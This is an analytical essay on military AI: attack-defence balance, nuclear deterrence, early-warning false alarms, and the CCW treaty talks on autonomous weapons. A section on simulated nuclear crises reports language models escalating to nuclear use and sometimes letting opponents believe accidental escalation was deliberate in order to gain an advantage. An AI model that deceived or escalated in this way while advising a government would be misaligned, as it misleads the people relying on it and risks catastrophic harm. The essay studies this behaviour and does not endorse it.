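In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished two meanings of an advantage for attack, according to Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). The first is how effective a given investment in attack is against an investment in defence, which mainly affects arms races. The second is how much a state gains by moving first, which mainly affects crises. Jervis argued that an advantage for attack worsens the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe and lead them to respond.

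Garfinkel and Dafoe study only the first meaning. They argue that in ground invasions, equal growth in both sides' forces helps the attacker at first and the defender later. In their simplest model, an attacker can strike at any of ten points along a front. The defender does not know which, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates its forces at one point. One unit is the largest force that can usefully fight at one point, and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength there to break through.

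| Size of each side's army | Attacking force that gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

With one unit each, the defender has 0.1 at each point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. With five units each, the defender has 0.5 at each point, which is enough to stop even the densest possible attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with France in 1940, whose fortifications did not cover the Belgian border. They think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

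They expect AI and robotics to have much the same effect as larger armies, because these technologies multiply the number of platforms a state can deploy. By their reasoning, defence against drone swarms may follow the same pattern, though missile defence probably does not. In Ukraine, both armies have enough drones to cover most of the front and neither advances quickly, which looks like the right-hand end of such a curve. But mines and trenches also slow attackers there, so drones may be only part of the reason.

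Missiles and long-range drones can reach their targets without breaking through a front line. The opening strikes on Iran, which killed its supreme leader, suggest that moving first brings a large advantage, but the size of that advantage also depends on how the United States would have done if Iran had struck first. The United States controlled the air and would probably have prevailed anyway, so it may have gained little by striking first. Iran probably had more to gain from doing so, since it could not fire launchers that were destroyed on the first morning. The pressure to strike first may therefore be stronger for the weaker side.

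How much AI contributed to that opening attack is uncertain, and the attack did not disarm Iran. In a crisis, leaders' beliefs about a surprise attack matter as much as its real effects, and a leader who sees only the first day of such a war could easily overestimate what such an attack achieves.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one. This disputes the common view that states are worse off the more technology favours attack. When attack has a moderate advantage, states need large arsenals to deter each other, and the wars that break out are big. A large advantage for attack makes war likely but short and less costly. This offers nuclear powers little reassurance, because a short war between them could be the most destructive of all.

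### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Between nuclear powers, the damage a first striker suffers depends on the victim's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Suppose nuclear war reduces each side's payoff by 5, ten times the value of peace, and the chances of winning are as before. A's payoff is then 0.65 − 5 = −4.35 if it strikes first and 0.4 − 5 = −4.6 if B does. A should therefore attack only if it is more than 95 percent sure that B is about to.

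Suppose A can find and destroy enough of B's weapons to reduce the damage from retaliation to 1, while an attack by B would still do damage of 5 to A. Striking first is then worth −0.35, and it is the better choice once q exceeds one sixth, the same threshold as in the first example. If the surviving weapons could still do damage of 2.5, q would have to exceed 46 percent. Even without new warheads, better tracking can therefore turn a reckless attack into one that a frightened government might consider.

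States protect their nuclear weapons largely by hiding them in submarines or on mobile trucks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) reviews how AI might threaten these hiding places and other parts of nuclear deterrence. On land, drones could watch missile trucks for long periods while software combined the video with other intelligence almost immediately. At sea, a navy could place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to detect passing submarines. The US Navy's Task Force Ocean set out to build ocean datasets and train software to track better than people can.

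Horowitz doubts that this will soon make a disarming strike possible. The attacker would have to know where every truck is at the same moment, pass the positions to its weapons and hit the trucks before they drive off. If 20 minutes pass between sighting and impact, a truck travelling at 40 km/h can be anywhere within about 13 km, an area of about 560 square kilometres. Cutting the delay to five minutes shrinks the area to about 35 square kilometres, so faster software would help a great deal, but the delay can't be shorter than the missile's flight time.

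The attacker also needs to destroy nearly every target. If it has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, it has only an 8 percent chance of destroying them all, and on average two or three survive. At 99 percent, the chance of destroying all 50 is about 60 percent. These are demanding standards for image-recognition software, given Maven's error rates in the Pentagon's data.

Submarines are even harder to find. Underwater drones have little room for batteries, and signals travel poorly through water, so a drone that found a submarine might struggle to report it. British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known narrow passages, but Horowitz thinks finding even these would take so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve as well as AI.

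Horowitz's technical case is persuasive for now, but it does not fully remove the fear. A government that relies on a few dozen launchers cannot inspect its rival's software and may assume the worst. It can respond fairly safely by building more launchers, moving them more often or adding decoys, or dangerously by preparing to fire as soon as it detects an attack.

### Losing a conventional war too fast

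A state with weak conventional forces may plan to use nuclear weapons early because it expects to lose otherwise. If AI lets a stronger rival find and destroy targets faster, the weaker state has more reason to rely on its nuclear weapons, even if nobody has threatened those weapons. Horowitz sees Russia as a possible example, since it considers its conventional forces inferior to those of the United States.

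Speed adds to the problem because a government that fears losing within hours may adopt launch on warning (firing before the enemy's missiles land) or pre-delegation (giving commanders advance permission to fire). Both leave less time to discover a mistake. Scharre's comparison to a stock-market flash crash is about machines reacting to machines, but Horowitz is also concerned with people under time pressure, who tend to rely on quick intuition when they need slow reasoning.

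The Soviet Union found one answer to this fear without AI. According to most accounts, its Perimeter system worked as follows:

1. If Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it notified the General Staff and waited for a reply.
2. If no reply came, it passed the authority to launch to local commanders.
3. It then fired rockets that broadcast the order to attack the United States.

Experts disagree about whether the Soviets ever fully deployed Perimeter, a system meant to ensure nuclear retaliation even if an attack killed their leaders. Such a system can make a crisis less dangerous, because a government that knows its retaliation will go ahead has less need to launch early. It can also start a war if it wrongly detects an attack while headquarters cannot respond.

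Putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles has similar risks and benefits. In 2018 President Putin described a Russian underwater drone, later named Poseidon, that would carry a large nuclear weapon. Observers dispute how close it is to deployment, but in theory it could wait off an enemy's coast for years. A vehicle that rarely returns to base could make retaliation more certain for a state with few weapons, but it would have no crew aboard to notice if something went wrong.

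Horowitz offers several reasons to expect restraint. Leaders want to keep control of their most destructive weapons, and armed forces want systems that work. Military planners have long prepared for crises in which they are losing a conventional war and have little time. Faster detection could also give leaders more time to think before a missile lands.

He concedes that some states run conventional and nuclear forces through the same command systems, so an attack on the conventional forces may also damage the nuclear ones. If American forces attacked a nuclear power's command sites as they did Iran's, they could accidentally cut its leaders off from their missiles, and those leaders would have little reason to believe it was unintentional.

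Accidents with autonomous systems raise the same difficulty of proof. A government can use photographs to show a navigational error, but it can hardly show a rival the code of a weapon that attacked the wrong ship. But Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest that states react more mildly when an incident destroys only a machine, so the crash of an uncrewed aircraft is much less dangerous than an accident in which the aircraft kills a crew.

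### The false alarm of 1983

In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported incoming American missiles. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. Oko used no machine learning, but Petrov's decision shows that a person can recognize a warning system's false alarm.

Some arithmetic shows why his doubt was reasonable and why doubt is harder in a crisis. Suppose a system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. In a calm period, when the chance of an attack on a given night is one in a million, about 99.9 percent of alarms are false. In a severe crisis, when the chance is one in 100, about 91 percent are real. Whether an officer should believe an alarm therefore depends on how likely he thought an attack was before it sounded.

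If AI reduced false alarms to one night in 100,000, about 91 percent of alarms in the calm period would still be false. An officer who knew the system was a hundred times better than the old one might not realise that. Horowitz worries mainly about this kind of overconfidence, because a future Petrov could defer to the machine, or a government could decide it needed fewer officers like him.

Another weakness of software that detects nuclear attacks is that engineers have to train it on simulated attacks. Engineers train image-recognition programs on many real examples, but there are no real nuclear missile attacks to learn from. An enemy or a third party might also hack the detection software or feed it false signals.

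Experiments and accidents show that people defer to machines. In a study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, which Horowitz cites, participants with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse on a monitoring task than participants without one. They missed events that the aid did not point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003, crews of the American Patriot missile system relied too heavily on it to tell friend from foe and shot down friendly aircraft.

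### How trust runs ahead of a technology and then behind it

Horowitz does not conclude that AI is bound to make warning systems more dangerous. He describes three stages in the relation between how well a technology works and how well people think it works:

1. In the automation-bias stage, people trust a new technology more than it deserves and stop looking for its errors.
2. In the trust-gap stage, failures have disappointed them, and they trust it less than they should even as it improves.
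3. In the calibrated stage, experience has brought expectations and performance together.

The first stage is the most dangerous for nuclear stability. Leaders may trust a faulty warning, or take risks they would otherwise avoid because they believe AI has shown them every enemy launcher. The second stage is also dangerous, because if good software could expose a false alarm in time, officers who ignored the software would be more likely to act on the alarm.

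Horowitz's example of the second stage is the American Civil War. Union generals kept muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles already worked well, and the delay probably hurt their army. More recently, surveys have found that soldiers who call for air support prefer an aircraft with a pilot to a drone with identical capabilities.

A little too much distrust could be useful in an early-warning centre, because an officer who slightly undervalues good software will check it more often, and checking takes only time. Horowitz recommends training because he and Kahn found that people who know a little about AI tend to be overconfident in it, and that more knowledge and experience reduce this error.

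The three stages are easier to recognise afterwards than at the time, and Horowitz admits that some products, such as DVD players, never went through them. Drone crews in Ukraine can reach the third stage in months, but officers who watch for nuclear missiles may never reach it because they lack the experience it requires. Pilots learn over thousands of flights how far to trust an autopilot, while these officers would learn how a warning system handles a real nuclear attack only if one came. Updates make this harder, since experience with one version may mislead people about the next.

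### Confidence in retaliation, state by state

Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces depends mainly on how sure it is that it could retaliate. A state confident of this gains little from faster but less reliable software, so it can wait. A state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike may accept an automatic response that sometimes fails, because the alternative could be no response.

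Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). North Korea and Israel have not.

| State | What Horowitz's theory suggests | What the state has said or done |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Caution, because it is confident in its forces | Promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop"; planned its B-21 bomber with a crew |
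| Russia | More interest in automation, because it relies more on nuclear weapons | Says people will keep control; has described the Poseidon drone |
| Pakistan | Possible temptation, because it feels vulnerable | Says people will keep control |
| North Korea | Possible temptation, because it feels vulnerable | Has made no such promise |

The United States and North Korea fit Horowitz's theory, though the absence of a promise of human control does not show that North Korea has automated anything. Pakistan has promised human control despite its vulnerability, but promises are easy to make in peacetime, so this is only weak evidence against the theory. Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to test it.

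Russia is harder to explain with a theory based on confidence in retaliation. Its huge inherited arsenal might imply caution, yet it has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Horowitz attributes that interest to Russia's conventional weakness, which is plausible but adds a second cause. Almost any behaviour can fit the theory if researchers can explain a secure state's risk-taking by its heavy reliance on nuclear weapons and an insecure state's caution by good sense. To test the theory, they would need to estimate each state's confidence independently, before looking at what it had automated.

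A state's confidence that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike depends partly on its rival's AI. If the United States used AI to track Chinese submarines better, China might become less confident and therefore more willing to automate its retaliation, even if its own forces had not changed. American restraint in automating nuclear command would not prevent this, because the pressure would come from American surveillance.

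The type of government may also affect how much a state automates. Autocrats like to make decisions themselves, which is a reason not to hand them to a machine. But they also distrust their officers, and software cannot refuse an order or join a coup. Horowitz suspects this distrust could lead some autocrats to accept more automation. A machine that obeys every launch order would also remove the chance of an officer doing what Petrov did.

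### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

No government is known to let a language model decide on nuclear use. But such models could influence a decision by drafting the assessments and options that people choose from, as Claude may have done in Iran. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how three language models behave when they play national leaders in a nuclear crisis. Studies from 2024 had found that older models tended to escalate in wargames, but most of those studies used single decisions or simple games.

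Payne, of King's College London, used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, which makes 21 games and 329 turns. One fictional state had 1,944 nuclear warheads, and the other had 347 but a much larger army. A turn went as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own judgment.
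2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ.
4. The simulation revealed both actions at once and moved territory towards the side that had escalated further.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. They saw descriptions of the actions but not their scores. When a model took a nuclear-level action, the simulation sometimes replaced it with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the side responsible knew this had happened. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, though half of those games ended well before the deadline.

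In 95 percent of games, at least one side made a move at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike. Two of the actions above that level are threats, so the share of games with an actual strike may be somewhat lower. The next table shows each model's record. Each model played a leader 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
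| Reached the level of limited nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened cities or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% (once) | 14% (twice) |
| Wins over other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins over other models, with deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times through simulated accidents, after choosing a final warning in one game and several smaller nuclear strikes in the other. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that its opponents took advantage of it. A safety test without time pressure would therefore have missed that it used nuclear weapons or came to the brink of all-out war in every game with a deadline.

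No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. Nuclear strikes seldom made an opponent back down. Payne gives the rate as 18 percent in one place and 14 percent (four of 28 cases) in another. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of games, and models sometimes let the opponent believe the escalation was deliberate to gain an advantage.

The rules encouraged much of this. A side gained territory by escalating further than its opponent, and enough territory won the game. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win before its victim replied. The simulation therefore left out much of the retaliation that deters real leaders. In the "first strike" scenario, the instructions said that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate" and that hesitation meant annihilation. A state that believed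 this should attack, by the calculation at the start of this section.

Payne notes that 21 games are too few for reliable statistics on every finding, and newer models have since replaced the three he tested. Deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the deadlines' apparent effect. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) adds that all the games were in English. Some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

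Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and the company Scale AI, ran a much larger test. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, 151 scenarios written by experts, varied which country had the leading role, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

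The apparent contradiction with Payne arises partly because Payne counts games that include any nuclear use, while the other study counts individual answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include at least one use, still far below Payne's 95 percent. The scoring, the deadlines and the back-and-forth between opponents probably account for much of the remaining gap. A low rate per answer therefore offers little reassurance about a model that advises a government through a long crisis.

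The wording of a prompt also affects how much models escalate. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic strike, DeepSeek's rate of nuclear threats and use rose by about eight percentage points, and the rates for GPT-5.2 and GLM rose by about four. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a non-nuclear dispute over Greenland, found that all eight of its models escalated more when the instructions emphasised coercion. Instructions that emphasised law and self-determination strongly reduced escalation.

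The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asked only once would not know whether the model would give a different answer the next time. The study has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether experts would have been more consistent or more restrained.

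The models' answers also depended on the country they advised. They chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31 percent of answers for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and about 10 percent for the United States. Some of the difference may reflect real strategy, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But if planners used such a model to predict a rival's next move, they might mistake the 31 percent for the chance of a North Korean attack, even though nearly all of those answers were only threats. Their estimate of q would then be well above one sixth.

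## Limits that states have proposed or agreed

Governments that fear a surprise attack can build more weapons or agree on limits with their rivals. A limit on military AI is useful if it makes leaders less afraid of one another or prevents accidents. But few governments will accept a limit that gets more of their own soldiers killed, because saving soldiers is a large part of why they want these weapons. This is a weakness of the proposal by Simmons-Edler and colleagues to keep people on the battlefield.

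Weapons of little military use are much easier to ban. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering or strike indiscriminately, banned lasers designed to blind people. No army relied on such lasers, so no soldiers died because of the ban. Anti-personnel mines protect troops defending a line, and the 1997 treaty banning them has been less successful. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia. AI-guided drones are more like mines than blinding lasers, since armies at war already depend on the drones.

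A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not affect most of the machines that save soldiers' lives today, because people steer the robots that carry supplies and usually choose the targets of drones with terminal guidance. But if jamming later made it impossible to control armed robots and drones from a distance, an army that had given up autonomy might have to send soldiers again.

### What each limit would ask of an army

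| Limit | What states would do | Cost in their own soldiers | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Give up machines that choose human targets themselves | Small now, larger if jamming defeats remote control | Very little before the weapons are used |
| Limits on area, time and type of target | Restrict where, how long and for what a weapon searches | Some missed attacks | Wreckage and the pattern of attacks |
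| Rule on human control | Have a person approve each target or the terms of the attack | Depends on when the person must decide | Orders and training, if states share them |
| Confidence-building measures | Exchange information on policies, tests and exercises | None, unless the information helps an enemy | Whether the exchange takes place |
| Incidents agreement | Keep machines at a distance, signal intentions, report accidents | Almost none in peacetime | Most breaches, because the other side is present |

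The effect of a limit on area depends heavily on its size. In Noah Tan's example, a drone swarm arrives twenty minutes after a tank formation is sighted. A tank driving at 30 km/h could be 10 km away by then. If the drones may search only within 3 km of the sighting, they will miss any tank that kept driving, but they will also not attack a tractor 8 km away. If the limit is 10 km, they may search an area eleven times as large, and they will spare the tractor only if their software can tell it from a tank.

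The most important part of a rule on human control is when the operator must approve the target. If approval must come just before impact, the drone needs a working radio link or a cable, and jamming can make the rule impossible to obey. If approval before launch is enough, the army loses little, but the operator may be approving an attack on something nobody has seen yet.

### An agreement modelled on the one for ships

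American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely during the 1960s, and some collided. In 1972 the two governments signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas. The agreement required crews to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, to signal their intentions, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The governments also promised several days' notice of dangerous exercises, and their navies met every year to go over complaints. The agreement did not limit how many ships or missiles either side could have.

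Neither side needed inspectors, because a captain knew at once when the other side pointed a gun at his ship. Both navies lost no lives by complying with the agreement, since neither gained anything from an accidental collision.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It could set a minimum distance between uncrewed vessels and another state's ships, require a signal that shows whether anyone is aboard, and provide a channel for warning that operators have lost control of a machine. The stray Ukrainian boat that exploded in a Romanian port came from a friendly country, but between rivals, a prompt warning might stop the victim from treating such an accident as an attack. The United States and China already have a 2014 memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air, which they could extend to uncrewed vessels and aircraft.

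The naval model has weaknesses here. Incidents may be more frequent when no crews are at risk, as Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest. A government could also describe a deliberate attack as a malfunction. To prove a real malfunction, the owner might have to show its rival the weapon's records, which could reveal how to defeat the weapon. In wartime, the agreement would have little effect between the warring countries, though it could still protect neutral ships.

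### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the CCW, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts were to draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding.

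A group on lethal autonomous weapons, chaired by Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, met for 30 days over three years and adopted a report on 4 September 2026. He presented it at a meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript, the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and confirms that the law of war applies to such weapons. It also calls for human judgment and control in their use, and for measures to reduce risks and hold people accountable.

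The experts dropped much of the earlier drafts to reach consensus. Brazil, Norway and Ireland regretted the loss of language on making weapons predictable and reliable, and traceable enough for investigators to reconstruct what a weapon did. Ireland also wanted legal reviews after a weapon is modified, and Norway wanted a person to authorise important changes to a weapon's mission or targets. These omissions matter because an update can turn a piloted drone into one that chooses its own targets. The American delegate said the group had needed more time to settle when and how states should review modifications.

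The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes the plan that Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had put forward. States would negotiate for 15 days in each of the next two years and complete a draft protocol, a binding addition to the CCW, by 2028. A group of seven countries had wanted 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027.

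Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, followed the conference for *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Most states supported Schialer's plan early in the week, but by Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark text that is still in dispute. Supporters then gave ground in stages:

1. On Friday afternoon the text proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone present seemed to understand.
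2. Overnight this became a protocol, then an instrument that states presumed would be a protocol, and then one with "binding and non-binding elements".
3. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states considered a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, but no longer one that had to be binding.
4. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. the text said "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

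The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026). Switzerland has a point, since the experts previously had to produce only elements of an instrument. But the conference did not agree that the instrument should be a treaty, and in 2028 a single objection could again prevent one.

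Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to seek them elsewhere. Groups of states did so for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and for cluster munitions in 2008. Singapore's delegate had warned in September that a binding treaty would hardly be effective without the states best able to build autonomous weapons. Such a treaty could still stigmatise the weapons, but it would do little to reassure a government whose main rival had not joined.

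### What the governments want

**The United States** favours voluntary norms. In September its delegate wanted further work on how existing law applies, and proposed that states exchange information on how they follow it. In 2023 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted on a resolution on autonomous weapons. Five states voted against it and eight abstained, and according to the UN's record the United States was in neither group. On 29 October 2026 the United States voted against a resolution calling for negotiations, along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The resolution passed with 163 votes in favour and nine abstentions.

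**Russia** argues that existing law is enough and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Its delegate said autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce harm under the law of war. By keeping the talks within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), Russia also keeps its veto over any agreement.

**China** told the September meeting that it supported developing rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate acceptable to all. It did not vote against the October resolution. But in a 2022 paper for the talks, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. A drone that its operator can call back would fall outside that description, so China could support a ban without giving up much.

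**Ukraine** did not speak in the September debate, and it was not among the seven states leading the push for a treaty or the five that voted no in October. Its defence ministry says a person makes the final decision on each target, so a rule requiring this should hardly constrain Ukraine today. A ban on autonomous weapons would be much riskier, because Ukraine has the smaller army and would have to trust Russia to obey.

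At the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states seeking a treaty. Many of these states want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The Red Cross wants to prohibit weapons that target people and those whose effects are unpredictable. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 CCW parties ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, just over half of the total. It later counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, but according to JURIST, some of these are only open to negotiating one.

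States that support a treaty do not always support the same rules. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye, which opposes a binding treaty, said the report's language on human judgment created no new legal standards and did not require constant direct control. India wanted to avoid stigmatising new technology. If drafters settle such disagreements with vague wording, more states can sign, but each can read the rule as permitting what it already does.

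### The Political Declaration and the Biden-Xi statement

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and more than 50 states, not including Russia or China, had endorsed it by the end of 2024. Endorsing states say they will review weapons for legality, test them throughout their service life and train the people who use them to avoid automation bias. They also say they will make it possible to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The first version called for human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but the version that states endorsed left this out.

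The declaration does not ask an army to give up a useful weapon, and better testing protects the army's own troops from faulty machines. But the declaration is not legally binding and provides no inspections. American policy has since moved away from parts of it. In 2025 the Pentagon made deep staff cuts at its main testing office, which are hard to reconcile with a promise of rigorous testing. That November the United States and Russia also opposed a UN First Committee resolution on military AI, which passed by 166 votes to five, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. American delegates' proposals in Geneva keep the declaration's voluntary approach, but the United States, which wrote the declaration, now does less to set an example.

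In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment addresses the most dangerous use of AI, and neither country would lose soldiers by keeping it. But it is narrow, since a president who approved a model's recommendation after two minutes would arguably comply, and it does not restrict software that detects attacks or tracks submarines.

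The statement has no legal force, and Biden has left office. Jensen and colleagues still counted both countries in 2026 among the nuclear-armed states that have promised human control in some form. But in November 2025 the United States opposed a UN resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, which passed by 115 votes to eight with 44 abstentions. The vote suggests that Washington is reluctant to accept wider commitments on the subject. It does not mean the United States has withdrawn its promise, since a government can reject a resolution's wording and still keep people in control.

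### Checking what software does

Nuclear arms treaties work partly because inspectors can count missiles and bombers. With autonomous weapons, the difference between a legal drone and a forbidden one may be a few lines of code, which the owner could change right after an inspection.

Inspectors could in principle compare a digital fingerprint of each drone's software with that of an approved version, without reading the code. Suppose an army has 10,000 drones and has put forbidden software on 100 of them. A random check of 100 drones would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of these, and a check of 300 would have a 95 percent chance. But the results would apply only to the day of the inspection, because the army could install the forbidden software on all 10,000 drones afterwards. Inspectors would also have to trust that the fingerprint came from the software the drone really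 runs, and an army at war would be very unlikely to let them near its drones.

Hardware is harder to change quickly than software. A drone without a processor that can analyse images cannot recognise a tank. Wreckage can reveal what a weapon might be able to do, as the Nvidia processors in Russian and Ukrainian drones show. But terminal guidance, which states would want to keep, needs much the same processor as full autonomy.

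Drones' behaviour also gives some clues about how much humans control them. If 500 drones attack within a minute and only 50 pilots are on duty, the pilots cannot be steering them all by hand, but they may have chosen every target beforehand. Radio silence is also ambiguous, because drones with terminal guidance or fibre-optic cables can attack without a radio link. Outsiders still cannot confirm a developer's public claim that drones chose their own targets near Chasiv Yar in 2024.

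A weapon could keep a record of who selected each target and when. After an incident, its owner could show investigators the relevant entry without handing over the whole program. Ukraine's points system for drone strikes shows that an army can keep such records when it has a reason to. The records would do little to prove compliance to a rival, because the owner could alter or withhold them. The experts dropped their language on traceability in September, so the new drafting group will have to revive the idea if it wants such records.

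Rivals can observe other things without seeing any code:

- **Numbers:** satellites can count large uncrewed ships and aircraft, though not small drones in cellars.
- **Deployments:** moving such vessels close to a rival's coast is visible and takes time.
- **Tests:** a trial with hundreds of drones needs space, and people nearby may film it.
- **Incidents:** a collision or an attack on the wrong ship leaves wreckage and witnesses on both sides.

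An agreement that limited deployments or required notice of large tests would be easier to check than one that limited autonomy itself. States could also agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft, which can be distinguished from crewed ones by their lack of a cockpit.

Even imperfect checks can change a state's decision. In the adoption game with extra costs, a state had to be more than 80 percent sure of its rival's restraint before holding back was the better choice. Suppose it starts out 70 percent sure, and a check would catch a cheating rival 42 percent of the time without ever accusing an honest one. If the check finds nothing, the state's confidence rises to just over 80 percent. If the check would catch a cheating rival only 10 percent of the time, confidence rises to about 72 percent, which is too low. Checks of software that an army can replace overnight are probably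 closer to the 10 percent case, while checks on the deployment of large vessels could be closer to the 42 percent case.

### Whether partial limits are worth having

Sceptics can point out that the states with the most to gain from autonomous weapons are the best placed to block a treaty. If those states signed, cheating would be easy to hide, and a government that obeyed might lose soldiers before it discovered the cheating. War also puts pressure on treaties. The states that left the mine treaty did so because they felt threatened. A limit could even do harm if it led a government to neglect defences against weapons a rival was secretly preparing.

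This argument is strong against relying on a ban on autonomy between enemies, but weaker against rules that benefit a state whatever its rival does. An army that tests its weapons properly is less likely to hit its own troops, as American Patriot crews did in 2003. A government that keeps people in charge of nuclear weapons is less likely to start a war over a false alarm. An incidents agreement works only if both sides keep it, but each can quickly see if the other stops.

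Because software is easy to update, a state would also lose less if its rival cheated. A state that had agreed not to use autonomous weapons against people could still develop the software and keep it ready, unless the treaty also banned development. If its rival broke the agreement, the state could respond within days, so the rival would gain only a short advantage. But both sides would know that either could abandon the limit overnight, and in a crisis each might suspect the other of having already done so.
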